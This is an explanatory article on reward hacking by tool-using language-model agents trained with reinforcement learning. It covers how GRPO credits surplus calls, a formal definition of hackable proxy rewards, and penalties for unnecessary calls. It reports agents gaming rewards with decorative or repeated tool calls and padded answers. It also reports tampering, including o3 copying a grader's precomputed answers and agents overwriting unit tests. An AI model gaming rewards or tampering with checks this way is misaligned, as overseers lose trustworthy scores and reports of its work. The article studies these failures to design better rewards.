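# Reward Hacking by Tool-Using AI Agents and Penalties for Unnecessary Tool Calls

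## How are tool-using agents trained, and what is reward hacking?

Reward hacking happens when an AI system raises the score it is trained to maximise in a way that does not serve the score's purpose. It can occur in AI agents, which are language models that work on a task in steps and can call outside programs, or tools, between them, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. During training, an agent can pick up habits that don't help with the task, such as repeating a search, ignoring what a tool returned or padding the answer. Some of these habits just go unpenalised, but others raise the score and so count as reward hacking.

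Each tool call takes time, often costs money, and uses up some of the limited text that the model can read at once. Researchers have therefore added penalties for tool calls to the training score, mostly in work from 2025 and 2026. Most of that work uses models of about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on tasks that take a few calls, so it is weak evidence of how the largest commercial agents behave over hours of work.

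### One rollout of a search agent

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a training recipe for search agents that later experiments often copy or use as a baseline. Its prompt instructs the model to reason whenever it gets new information, to call a search engine if it lacks some knowledge, and to answer once it needs nothing more. The prompt also includes the line "You can search as many times as you want", although the software stops each rollout (one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer) after four actions.

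In one of their examples, the model must find the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. The model first writes a sentence of reasoning, then a query between two markers. When the software detects the closing marker, it pauses the model, runs the query against a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, adds the top three passages to the model's context and lets the model continue. The first search identifies the singer as Britney Spears. The second, for her birthplace, returns McComb, Mississippi, which fully answers the question. The model still runs a third search, for McComb's location, which returns that McComb is a city in Mississippi, before it answers correctly.

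Jin and colleagues describe the third search as self-verification, while noting that the model already had enough information after the second. The search also fits the definition of a redundant call, one that adds nothing to what the agent already has, and the rollout would have earned the same reward without it. The first two searches appear to have helped, since a model trained without a search tool wrongly guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

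### Outcome and process rewards

The score in that example is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer or end state. It is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 if not. Outcome rewards can also give partial credit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 0.8 billion parameters with three different outcome rewards: exact match, partial credit for overlapping words, and partial credit with a floor of 0.1 for a wrong but well-formed answer. At equal training length, the models trained with exact match did worst with every random seed, even when they were evaluated by exact match.

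Other developers reward parts of the tool use itself. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) list rewards for correct formatting, naming the right tool and the share of calls that run successfully. They rejected all of these for their own agent, which serves simulated customers by working on a database. Instead, they gave it 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, partly to prevent reward hacking, since an agent cannot earn reward for the syntax of its calls if only the completed task counts. This reward does not discourage unnecessary calls, however, because making them does not change the score.

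A process reward is given for individual steps within the rollout. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for searches. After each search, a frozen copy of the model receives only the question and the documents found so far, and the software measures the probability that the copy assigns to the reference answer. A search gets credit if that probability rises between the search and the end of the rollout, so an early search also gets credit for what it makes possible later. A repeated search just before a productive one could get the same credit, so the method gives no positive credit to any search that returns only documents the agent has already seen. Compared with training on the outcome alone, the best version raised average accuracy by 4.80 percentage points on a 7-billion-parameter model and by 1.03 points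 on a 3-billion-parameter model.

### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

Training needs a rule for turning rewards into changes in the policy, the agent's learned rule for choosing its next output. Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied on a large scale. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

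advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training then raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. To limit the change, training caps how much a single update can gain from shifting a probability and penalizes drift from a reference model. In search agents, the update covers the reasoning, the queries and the answer, but not the retrieved passages, since the model did not write them.

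Take four rollouts of one question, two of them correct. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Rollout | Tool calls | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | correct | 1 | +1 |
| B | 6 | correct | 1 | +1 |
| C | 1 | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| D | 3 | wrong | 0 | −1 |

(Some implementations, including that of Wang and colleagues, use the sample standard deviation, which turns these values into about ±0.87 and changes nothing else.)

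With an outcome reward, every token the model wrote in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. If one call was enough to answer the question, all five surplus calls in rollout B receive +1, the same as the useful call in rollout A. The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens of each rollout, so a single token in a long rollout counts for somewhat less, but its advantage is still positive. The opposite error occurs in rollout D if its second search found the right page and the model misread it. Training then discourages the good search along with the bad answer.

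How strongly training reinforces a rollout depends on the other rollouts in its group. If only one rollout in four is correct, its advantage is about +1.73, so on a hard question training more strongly reinforces the correct rollout's behavior, useful or not. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero, and the group provides no signal favoring one tool call over six.

Giving rollouts A and B equal credit creates no pressure to reduce the number of tool calls, though it does not by itself increase the number either.

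Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, measured how much credit was misassigned in a Search-R1 run on a 3-billion-parameter model. Of the tokens that received positive credit, 33 to 40 percent belonged either to redundant searches or to rollouts that reached the right answer without retrieving it. Conversely, of the search tokens leading up to the first result that contained the answer, 38 to 51 percent were in rollouts that then answered wrongly. The 33 to 40 percent figure combines two different problems, and it counts every search after the first result containing the answer as redundant, even a sensible double-check.

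### From a boat race to a formal definition

A match with a reference answer is a proxy reward, a number that training maximises as a stand-in for what the designer wants. The best-known case of a proxy going wrong comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course, but the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to when they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way.

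Google DeepMind (2020) later explained the race as a failure of reward shaping, which means giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping is safe when the extra reward is "potential-based", meaning the agent gains it by moving to a better position and loses it by moving back, so going in circles earns nothing. The points for targets were not potential-based, and they changed which behaviour was optimal.

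Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) for its proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy (here from π′ to π) raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

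Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell when by inspection.

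The condition is much stricter over the set of all stochastic policies (those that choose actions with some probability). Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is unhackable over this set only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. The proof is short for policies that may toss a coin at the start and stick with the outcome. Take a policy that is best on both rewards and one that is worst on both; if no such policies exist, the pair of rewards is already hackable. Suppose a third policy does as well on the true reward as a 40 percent chance of the best policy (and otherwise the worst), but as well on the proxy as a 60 percent chance. A policy with a 50 percent chance of each then beats the third policy on the true reward and loses to it on the proxy, so the proxy is hackable. To rule out such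 reversals, the two percentages must agree for every policy, which makes the two rankings the same.

For a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, given a small extra condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found missing from the original theorem. But training adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously, so the more restrictive result probably describes language models better.

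The theorem shows that designers cannot expect a safe proxy by default, but it does not estimate how often an agent will exploit an unsafe one. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from a guarantee of hacking. They call their definition "arguably too strict" because one reversed pair anywhere makes a reward hackable, even if training would never come across it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also says the standard for an unhackable proxy is too restrictive, and proposes a different definition.

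### Waste, gaming and tampering

The definition applies to tool calls. Suppose a designer values a correct answer at 1 and each surplus call at −0.01, while the proxy counts only correct answers. A policy that gets 80 percent of questions right with no surplus calls is worth 0.80 per question to the designer. A policy that gets 82 percent right with five surplus calls per question is worth only 0.77, yet it scores higher on the proxy. An ordinary outcome reward is therefore hackable under the definition. If the five calls had left accuracy at 80 percent, the two policies would have tied on the proxy, and the example would not show hackability, because the definition requires the proxy to reverse the designer's ranking.

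A tool call is wasteful if it uses the designer's resources without changing the reward. The third search in the perfume example may be one such call. Many papers describe wasteful calls as reward hacking, but this is a loose use of the term because the agent gains nothing from them.

Gaming is different in that the useless behaviour earns reward. *LexiHorizon* (2026), a method for long searches, warns that an unconditional bonus for tool use would let a rollout earn more by making more calls. Its own bonus is 0.5 percent of the accuracy reward per call, up to 15 percent at 30 calls, so a rollout with no accuracy reward gets no bonus. However, if two answers are equally good, one that took 30 calls still scores higher than one that took three. Whether that is a flaw depends on how much searching the task needs.

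In tampering, the agent interferes with the test or the grader. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists coding cases, such as overwriting unit tests and replacing scoring functions, and contrasts them with answers that pass a checker without the reasoning it was meant to test. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with a command line and Python, and found exploits in 0 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9 percent (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) of runs. These rates cover six kinds of exploit, including tampering, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied it. This took two tool calls, while the honest solution takes about eight, so judging runs by the number of calls would have favoured cheating. Restricting what the agents could access and making similar repairs to the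 test environment removed 87.7 percent of the exploits without lowering task success.

The line between gaming a reward and tampering with it is not sharp. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, since a reward function could in principle forbid it. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour and separated agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended limits of their environment, but they describe their categories as somewhat overlapping. The distinction is still useful for tool calls, because securing the grader does not prevent redundant searches.

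Developers change the reward to discourage waste and gaming. A minimality penalty lowers the reward as the number of calls grows, or as it exceeds an estimate of what the task needs. A necessity penalty lowers the reward for each call that a rule or an AI judge (a language model that scores another model's answer or steps) marks as unnecessary. Either penalty produces a new proxy reward, and the theorem about hackable proxies still applies.

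## How can extra calls and padded answers raise the reward?

Extra calls raise an agent's reward when a term in the reward gives credit for them. Designers mostly add such terms to help the agent learn. A term might give credit for making the expected calls, add a bonus for using a tool at all, or check that the answer contains the right facts. An outcome reward has no such term, yet some agents trained on one still make unnecessary calls.

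### Credit for the expected calls

Some datasets include a gold call chain for each task, meaning the sequence of tool calls that the dataset treats as the correct solution. A program can then score an agent by comparing its calls with that chain. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that match a gold call, and recall is the share of gold calls that the agent made. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

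F1 = 2 × matching calls ÷ (calls made + gold calls)

Suppose the gold chain has three calls.

| Calls made | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three gold calls | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The three gold calls, one of them twice | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Two of the gold calls | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| The three gold calls and 15 others | 0.17 | 1 | 0.29 |

The repeated call lowers F1 from 1 to 0.86 because it adds a call without adding a match. Recall stays at 1, and would stay there even after fifteen useless calls. If recall is the reward, an agent that is unsure about a call should always make it. With F1, an extra call raises the expected score only if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1, or 45 percent for a chain that scores 0.9.

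*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of reward on chemistry questions. In a typical question, the agent must look up a compound's identifier and pass it to another tool to get the molecular weight. The reference solutions use two to six tool calls, 3.15 on average. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, for 100 steps with each reward. They left out their main recipe's supervised warm-up on worked solutions because it might have hidden a reward's flaws.

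| Reward | Calls per question | Calls to a tool already used | Episodes without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of gold calls (tool and arguments) | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97% |
| F1 over tool names | 3.13 | 0.6% | 0% |
| F1 over calls (tool and arguments) | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0% |
| F1 over tool names, plus credit for values in the answer | 3.16 | 3.9% | 0% |

The model trained on recall chose 98.25 percent of the gold tools, but its precision fell from 85.09 percent before training to 19.70 percent after, so the reward made it much worse at choosing tools.

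Both symptoms follow from the reward. A second call to the same tool with different arguments is another guess at a gold call, and a wrong guess costs nothing, which probably explains why half the calls went to tools the model had already used. The reward also ignored the final answer, so the model gained nothing by stopping, while one more call might still match. Nearly every episode ran until the software cut it off after 16 turns. (The average of 18.33 calls suggests that the model put several calls into some turns.)

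Dariani and colleagues conclude that the precision term alone prevents this. Their closest comparison, between the recall reward and the F1 reward over calls, supports them, since the two use the same matching rule and differ only in whether surplus calls are penalized. Penalizing repeats specifically seems to have mattered less. F1 over tool names treats the calls as a set, so it doesn't penalize using a tool twice, yet the model trained on it repeated tools least. The F1 rewards also made the model miss more of the gold tools. With F1 over calls, it chose 89.98 percent of them, about eight points fewer than with recall. The experiment covers one model and one benchmark, but the effect is too large to attribute to noise.

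A weak penalty may not stop the guessing. In *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025) trained models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters to write out the tool calls that a request needs. When penalties were mild, the models hedged by adding calls, because redundant calls still earned a little reward. The researchers then multiplied the credit for tool names and arguments by the number of expected calls divided by the number of calls made. Under this rule, a model that makes four calls when the dataset expects two gets half the credit. For tool names, the score changes from recall to precision whenever the model makes too many calls. The paper doesn't give counts for the hedging, so it is weaker evidence than the chemistry experiment.

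### Bonuses for using a tool

Designers often add a bonus for tool use because an agent may otherwise stop using tools. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyesV2*, trained a model to answer questions about images using Python code. Its early code was often faulty, and it gradually stopped writing code and answered directly. *S1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for scientific images, reports a similar collapse in tool use with a more obvious cause, a reward that gave a perfect tool-use score to rollouts with no calls.

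Hong and colleagues responded by adding a bonus for writing code. The model first learned to write code that ran, but later in training it settled on writing exactly one block of code per question, typically containing only placeholder comments. The bonus depended on the presence of code, and a comment is easier to write than a working program. Such a block is a decorative call, meaning that its result doesn't affect the reasoning or answer that follows. The researchers call this reward hacking, and the term fits because the empty block earned the bonus. They went on to teach tool use from worked examples before reinforcement learning, and then rewarded only accuracy and format.

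An agent has a reason to make extra calls when it earns a bonus for every call rather than once per question. Srinivasan demonstrated this in *Learning When to Use Tools* with a simulated agent, a network of about 6,000 parameters rather than a language model. It could think, calculate, look up a fact or answer, for at most ten steps. Under one reward function, the agent earned 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for every call to a tool that suited the task, and lost 0.01 per step. Repeating a suitable call earned the bonus again, even though the agent already had the result. The trained agent made 8.1 calls per episode, where one or two would have been enough. Those calls earned about 0.8 in bonuses, nearly as much as a correct answer. Accuracy stayed at 98 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

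Larger models show a milder version of the effect. In *CodeDance*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on image questions and tested a bonus for each successful tool call in a rollout with a correct answer. With the bonus, the model averaged 2.26 turns and 65.6 percent accuracy across seven benchmarks, compared with 1.42 turns and 66.8 percent when it was rewarded only for accuracy and format. The bonus raised accuracy by more than a point on two of the three visual search benchmarks but lowered it by about six points on one of the counting benchmarks. The reward they proposed instead depends on the share of calls that succeed, not their number, and shrinks when most rollouts of a question are already correct. The model trained with that reward reached 68.1 percent accuracy.

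Under GRPO, even a tiny bonus can dominate the training signal. Suppose four rollouts are all correct and one earns an extra 0.01 for a needless call. The mean reward is 1.0025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0043, so that rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, as much as a lone correct rollout gets among three failures. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the general problem that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies small reward differences within a group. The size of the bonus matters when a group contains both right and wrong answers, but on questions the agent always gets right, the bonus alone determines the advantages, however small it is.

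The same arithmetic applies to credit for correct format, such as the floor of 0.1 in one of the rewards that Jayadas and colleagues tested. If all five answers in a group share no word with the reference and only one is well-formed, that one gets an advantage of +2. This can help early in training, when the agent has yet to learn the format. The floor adds nothing to better answers, so one with a word-overlap score of 0.5 earns 0.5. However, a rambling answer with a single correct word can score below 0.1, and so earn less than a well-formed answer with no correct words.

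Some incentives to use tools help. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) subtracted 0.1 from a rollout's reward if the agent did not search and another 0.1 if it gave no answer. The first penalty amounted to a bonus for searching once, whether or not the search was needed, but a second search earned nothing extra. Together, the penalties raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter search agent from 39.1 to 42.9 percent, mainly by stopping a collapse in which the agent stopped giving answers.

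### Credit for arguments given to the wrong tool

A reward can also split a single call into parts and score each one. ToolRL, an earlier system, adds up separate scores for the tool's name, the names of its arguments and their values. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *MATCH* that a call to the wrong tool can then still earn a substantial reward if its arguments match those of the correct call. Many tools take the same kind of input, such as a city or a date, so an agent can often earn credit by copying these from the request without knowing which tool to use.

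Their alternative makes each part depend on the one before. A correct tool name earns 0.4. If the name is right, the correct set of argument names earns another 0.3, and if both are right, the correct values earn the last 0.3. A call to the wrong tool with correct arguments therefore earns 0, whereas adding up the same weights without these conditions would give it 0.6.

On API-Bank, a benchmark of tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.19 percent accuracy with this reward and 65.33 percent with ToolRL's. Both runs used a training schedule that favors questions near the limit of the model's ability. Without the schedule, the gap was much smaller, at 66.67 percent to 64.32 percent. The comparison supports the new reward but does not show how much the leak mattered, because it replaces the whole scoring rule and does not measure how often wrong-tool calls earned credit.

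Like recall, the new reward still does not penalize extra calls. It averages scores over the gold calls, so a call that matches none of them does not change the reward. For each gold call, the program picks the best-scoring unused call to the same tool. An agent unsure of a date could therefore make the call three times with different dates and receive credit for the best one. Liu and colleagues do not report such behavior.

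### Padded answers

As with tool calls, a reward can check that a final answer contains the right content without checking for extra content. The last reward in the chemistry experiment gave half its weight to what Dariani and colleagues call value inclusion, the share of the values returned by the gold calls that appear verbatim in the final answer. An answer that lists every value any tool returned would get full credit for value inclusion, even if it didn't indicate which one the user needed. A more focused answer can lose credit. In one of their examples, the model looks up a compound's identifier, 612298, uses it to find the molecular weight, 217.06, and reports only the weight. This answer would lose credit for omitting the identifier, although the identifier was needed only to find the weight.

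The researchers do not report that their model padded its answers, but they found this reward the least stable of the F1 rewards. They attribute the instability to requiring exact matches. Only 57 percent of the numerical values matched exactly, while 92 percent were correct to within 1 percent.

Padding appeared in early experiments for *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains search agents with a language model in place of the search engine. With an exact-match reward, the agent wrote excessively long answers, which raised the chance of including the correct one. A literal comparison of the whole answer with the reference would give such an answer 0, so padding could only have raised the reward if the matching was looser than exact. *ZeroSearch* switched to F1 over words, which falls with each added word that isn't in the reference. If the reference has two words and a ten-word answer includes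 both, the reward is 2 × 2 ÷ (10 + 2), or 0.33.

F1 leaves some room for hedging because adding a doubtful word can raise the expected score if the word is likely enough to match. Under strict exact match, one wrong word reduces the score to zero. Xu and colleagues found only a tiny difference in this direction. Early in training, answers averaged 2.85 words with F1 and 2.42 with exact match.

Agents can also pad the text around a tool call. The models that Paprunia and colleagues trained tended to announce a correct call before making it, which can break software that expects only the call. They kept doing this as long as the extra text only partly reduced the reward. The habit faded quickly once any extra text reduced the reward to zero.

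Rules like these work for short answers with a known reference. Developers often score longer answers with an AI judge or a reward model, which is a model trained on human preferences to score text. Both can favor length. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among the preferred answers in the training data, so reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and language models trained to maximize their scores write more. But people sometimes have good reason to prefer a longer answer. Two corrections that weakened the link between length and reward also made the reward models worse at predicting human preferences overall.

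A fair test must therefore separate length from content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared a response with the same response plus filler, and a complete response with a truncated one. A judge that scores only quality should prefer the version without filler in the first comparison and the complete response in the second. Three judges favored the filler, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44, while a Claude model slightly penalized it, at −0.12. All four preferred the complete response in at least 88 percent of cases, so the three that favored filler could still recognize missing content.

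Whether a reward model favors long or short answers depends on the model and the task. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models prefer a correct solution to a grade-school math problem over an incorrect one. A model based on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model, chose correctly 83.7 percent of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5 percent when it was concise. Four newer reward models did better with concise solutions, in one case by 25 points. Padding an answer would have helped with the first model and hurt with the others.

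Detail, like length, can mislead a judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that judges of answers about images tend to favor the answer that looks more informative, even when it is wrong. The judges were right more than 65 percent of the time on the original data, where the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32 percent of cases. When the researchers raised that share to 50 percent, accuracy fell to just above chance. None of these four works involved training a tool-using agent, so they show that padding can earn a higher score but do not show that search agents learn to pad.

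### Surplus calls under an outcome reward

The simplest way to avoid all these problems is to reward only the final result, as Zhao and colleagues did with their customer-service agent. They argue that this prevents the agent from gaming call syntax and lets it reach the right outcome by any route, whereas scoring it against a gold call chain penalizes valid alternatives. They even removed the part of the benchmark's original reward that required the agent to mention certain facts to the customer, because it interfered with learning correct tool use. But an agent that makes the right change to the database and leaves the customer's question unanswered now gets full reward.

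In Zhao and colleagues' training runs, the number of turns rose at first and then leveled off at about 21 to 23. Meanwhile, the agent made fewer calls to three general-purpose tools, even though none of them carried a penalty: a calculator, a tool for writing down thoughts, and a transfer to a human. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training reduced the agent's reliance on tools that contribute little. The drop in transfers has a simpler explanation, since an agent that hands a solvable task to a human fails the task and gets no reward. In the *CodeDance* experiment, training on accuracy and format also reduced the average number of turns, from 1.71 to 1.42.

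Other agents did keep making surplus calls, and the learning algorithm seems to matter. Xu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with the same exact-match reward and three algorithms. On questions that usually need one search, the results were:

| Algorithm | Searches per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1.02 | 52.0% |
| GRPO | 1.03 | 51.2% |
| PPO | 1.96 | 52.0% |

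The second search made by the model trained with PPO did not improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute the extra search to the additional network that PPO uses to predict rewards, which they think is too inaccurate to penalize redundant searches. They did not test this explanation directly, and a 3-billion-parameter model made one search per question with all three algorithms.

Useless text can also spread by coincidence. In another PPO run, the agent produced more and more of the markers that open a passage of reasoning, until its performance collapsed. In the ten training steps before the collapse, the number of markers correlated with the reward at 0.43, compared with roughly zero in a stable run. The reward function gave no credit for markers, but Xu and colleagues suspect that they happened to appear in successful rollouts and that training reinforced them along with everything else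 in those rollouts.

GRPO itself introduces a length bias because it averages over the tokens in each rollout. A wrong rollout with an advantage of −1 gets a penalty of −0.005 per token if it has 200 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains that training therefore discourages long failures less strongly than short ones. Among correct rollouts, short ones get more reinforcement per token. An agent that mostly fails may thus drift toward longer outputs, and one that mostly succeeds toward shorter ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect minor in GRPO, since the two tendencies roughly balance within a training step. Removing the average over length avoids the bias but makes the updates noisier. This work concerns text length, and it is less clear whether the bias also adds tool calls.

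The simplest reason agents make extra calls is that the calls sometimes help. In Srinivasan's simulation, the agent could get 90 percent of easy questions right without a tool, and nearly all of them with the right tool. An agent rewarded for correct answers, with only a small penalty per step, used a tool on almost every task. Srinivasan describes these calls as "free insurance".

Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as reward hacking. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) counts it as reward hacking, and defines "tool-call hacking" as earning high reward for format and correct answers while the agent's reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. Under the stricter use of the term, PPO's second search is waste rather than reward hacking, because it gained the agent nothing.

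Insurance calls, by contrast, do raise the reward. Srinivasan's agent reached 99.7 percent accuracy with 1.32 calls per task. A second agent, penalized 0.05 for each call during training, reached 98.5 percent with 1.00. If each call is as bad for the designer as losing 0.1 correct answers, as Srinivasan assumed, the first agent is worth 0.865 per task and the second 0.885. The first agent then does better on the outcome reward but worse by the designer's own standard, which is the reversal in the formal definition of a hackable reward. But if a call is as bad as losing less than about 0.04 correct answers, the first agent is better on both measures and its extra calls are worth making. Whether the extra calls are reward hacking therefore depends on how bad each call is for the designer.

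## What makes a tool call necessary?

To penalize unnecessary calls, developers need a rule for deciding which calls were necessary. Researchers use at least five such rules, which can classify the same search differently.

### Five definitions

The simplest rule counts a call as necessary if it appears in the gold call chain. This rule requires a reference solution for every task and gives every model the same label, regardless of what the model already knows. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about images, instead judges calls against a path of necessary evidence. It sorts the remaining calls into four groups: those that repeat earlier evidence, pursue the wrong goal, use the wrong tool, or return evidence that the agent ignores. Using the wrong tool was the most common of these failures in every model tested, so a call can be useless even when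 the task requires a tool.

Under a second rule, the agent attempts the task several times, and a program finds the correct rollout with the fewest calls. Any calls beyond that number are surplus. OTC, a method for penalizing calls, uses this count. Reinforcement learning already produces the repeated attempts and checks the answers, so the rule takes little extra work to apply. However, it doesn't identify which calls were needed, only how many.

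Under a third rule, a call is necessary if a competent model could not have answered without it. A human annotator or an AI judge decides this, usually after reading a single rollout. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) similarly divides tasks into those that strictly require a tool, those a model can answer from its own knowledge, and mixtures of the two. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, object that such labels mostly cover obvious cases, such as fetching the weather or paraphrasing a text. In less obvious cases, a small model may need a calculator for a problem that a large one can solve without it.

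Their alternative has the model attempt each question ten times without tools, and counts a tool as necessary if the model fails at least once. The labels depend on the number of tries. Averaged over four models, the share of arithmetic problems labeled as needing a tool rose from 26.2 percent with five tries to 34.7 percent with fifteen. A filter on the training data of an agent called Metis also checks for consistent success. In *Position*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) defend a similar general principle, that agents should call a tool only if they cannot complete the task reliably by reasoning over what they already have. Success on all ten tries is one possible threshold for "reliably".

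The fifth rule compares the expected gain from a call with its cost. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, write it as

P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool) > (λ ÷ R) × extra cost of the tool

where R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight that the designer gives to cost. Applying the rule requires success rates with and without the tool, and a price. If λ is zero, as it is under a pure outcome reward, any improvement justifies a call, even one of 0.01 percentage points.

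### One fact under all five definitions

Suppose a model recalls a fact correctly 60 percent of the time and gets it right 95 percent of the time with a search.

| Definition | What it takes to measure | Is the search necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| The call is in the gold chain | A reference solution | Yes, if the reference includes a search |
| It belongs to the smallest successful count | Several rollouts and an answer checker | No: at least one of eight tries without search succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4⁸ = 99.9% |
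| A competent model could not answer without it | A human or AI judge | No, if the fact is widely known |
| This model does not succeed consistently without it | Several tries without the tool | Yes: all eight tries succeed with probability 0.6⁸ = only 1.7% |
| Its expected gain exceeds its cost | Success rates with and without the tool, and a price | Yes, if a search costs less than 0.35 correct answers |

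The smallest count and the test for consistent success can give opposite results on the same eight tries. The smallest count depends on the model's best try and the consistency test depends on its worst, so they are more likely to disagree as the number of tries grows. Neither accounts for how much a search would help. The next table shows both measures for three facts, again with eight tries.

| Correct without search | Correct with search | Smallest count: chance that search counts as necessary | Consistent success: chance that search counts as necessary | Expected gain |
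|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 66% | 100% | 90 points |
| 60% | 95% | 0.1% | 98% | 35 points |
| 95% | 95% | 0% | 34% | 0 points |

For the first fact, a lucky recall makes a very useful search look unnecessary about a third of the time. Guessing makes this worse on yes-or-no questions, where a model guessing at random gets at least one of eight answers right 99.6 percent of the time. The test for consistent success makes the opposite error, often classing a search for the third fact as necessary even though searching gains nothing there.

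Other thresholds fall in between. Zeng and colleagues call a problem simple if the model solves it in at least half of eight tries. A fact the model gets right 60 percent of the time would meet that threshold about 83 percent of the time. A test with a single try would label a search for that fact necessary 40 percent of the time, by chance.

The expected gain avoids these problems but needs more data. With eight tries with the tool and eight without, the estimated gain for the 60 percent fact has a standard error of about 19 points. The estimate is precise enough to detect a gain of 35 points most of the time, but far too imprecise to detect a gain of five.

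### How often models make redundant calls

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured the gains from tool calls directly by running seven models on the same questions three times: without a tool, with a required tool call, and with the choice left to the model. They determined when a call should have been made (the normative part of their framework), examined what the model did (the descriptive part), and tried to improve its decisions (the prescriptive part). In each part, they separated need (whether the model answers well enough alone), utility (how much the tool changes the score) and affordability (whether the gain is worth the price).

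The table shows results for 500 requests from real chat logs to describe a person, place or other entity. The score is the share of factual claims that an AI judge found correct. The last column gives the score a model would get if it searched exactly when searching helped.

| Model | Searched | Search would have helped | Score without search | Score with its own choices | Score with perfect choices |
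|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30% | 61% | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56% | 51% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 95% | 60% | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Llama3.2-3B-IT | 100% | 57% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mistral3.1-24B-IT | 0% | 51% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Gemma3-27B-IT | 92% | 59% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 39% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Four of the seven models searched more often than was useful. The Llama model searched on every question, and 43 percent of its searches did nothing or made the answer worse. Qwen3-30B-IT searched needlessly on at least 35 percent of the questions and Gemma on at least 33 percent, and these shares are higher if the models also missed some useful searches. The other three models searched too little, including Mistral, which never searched.

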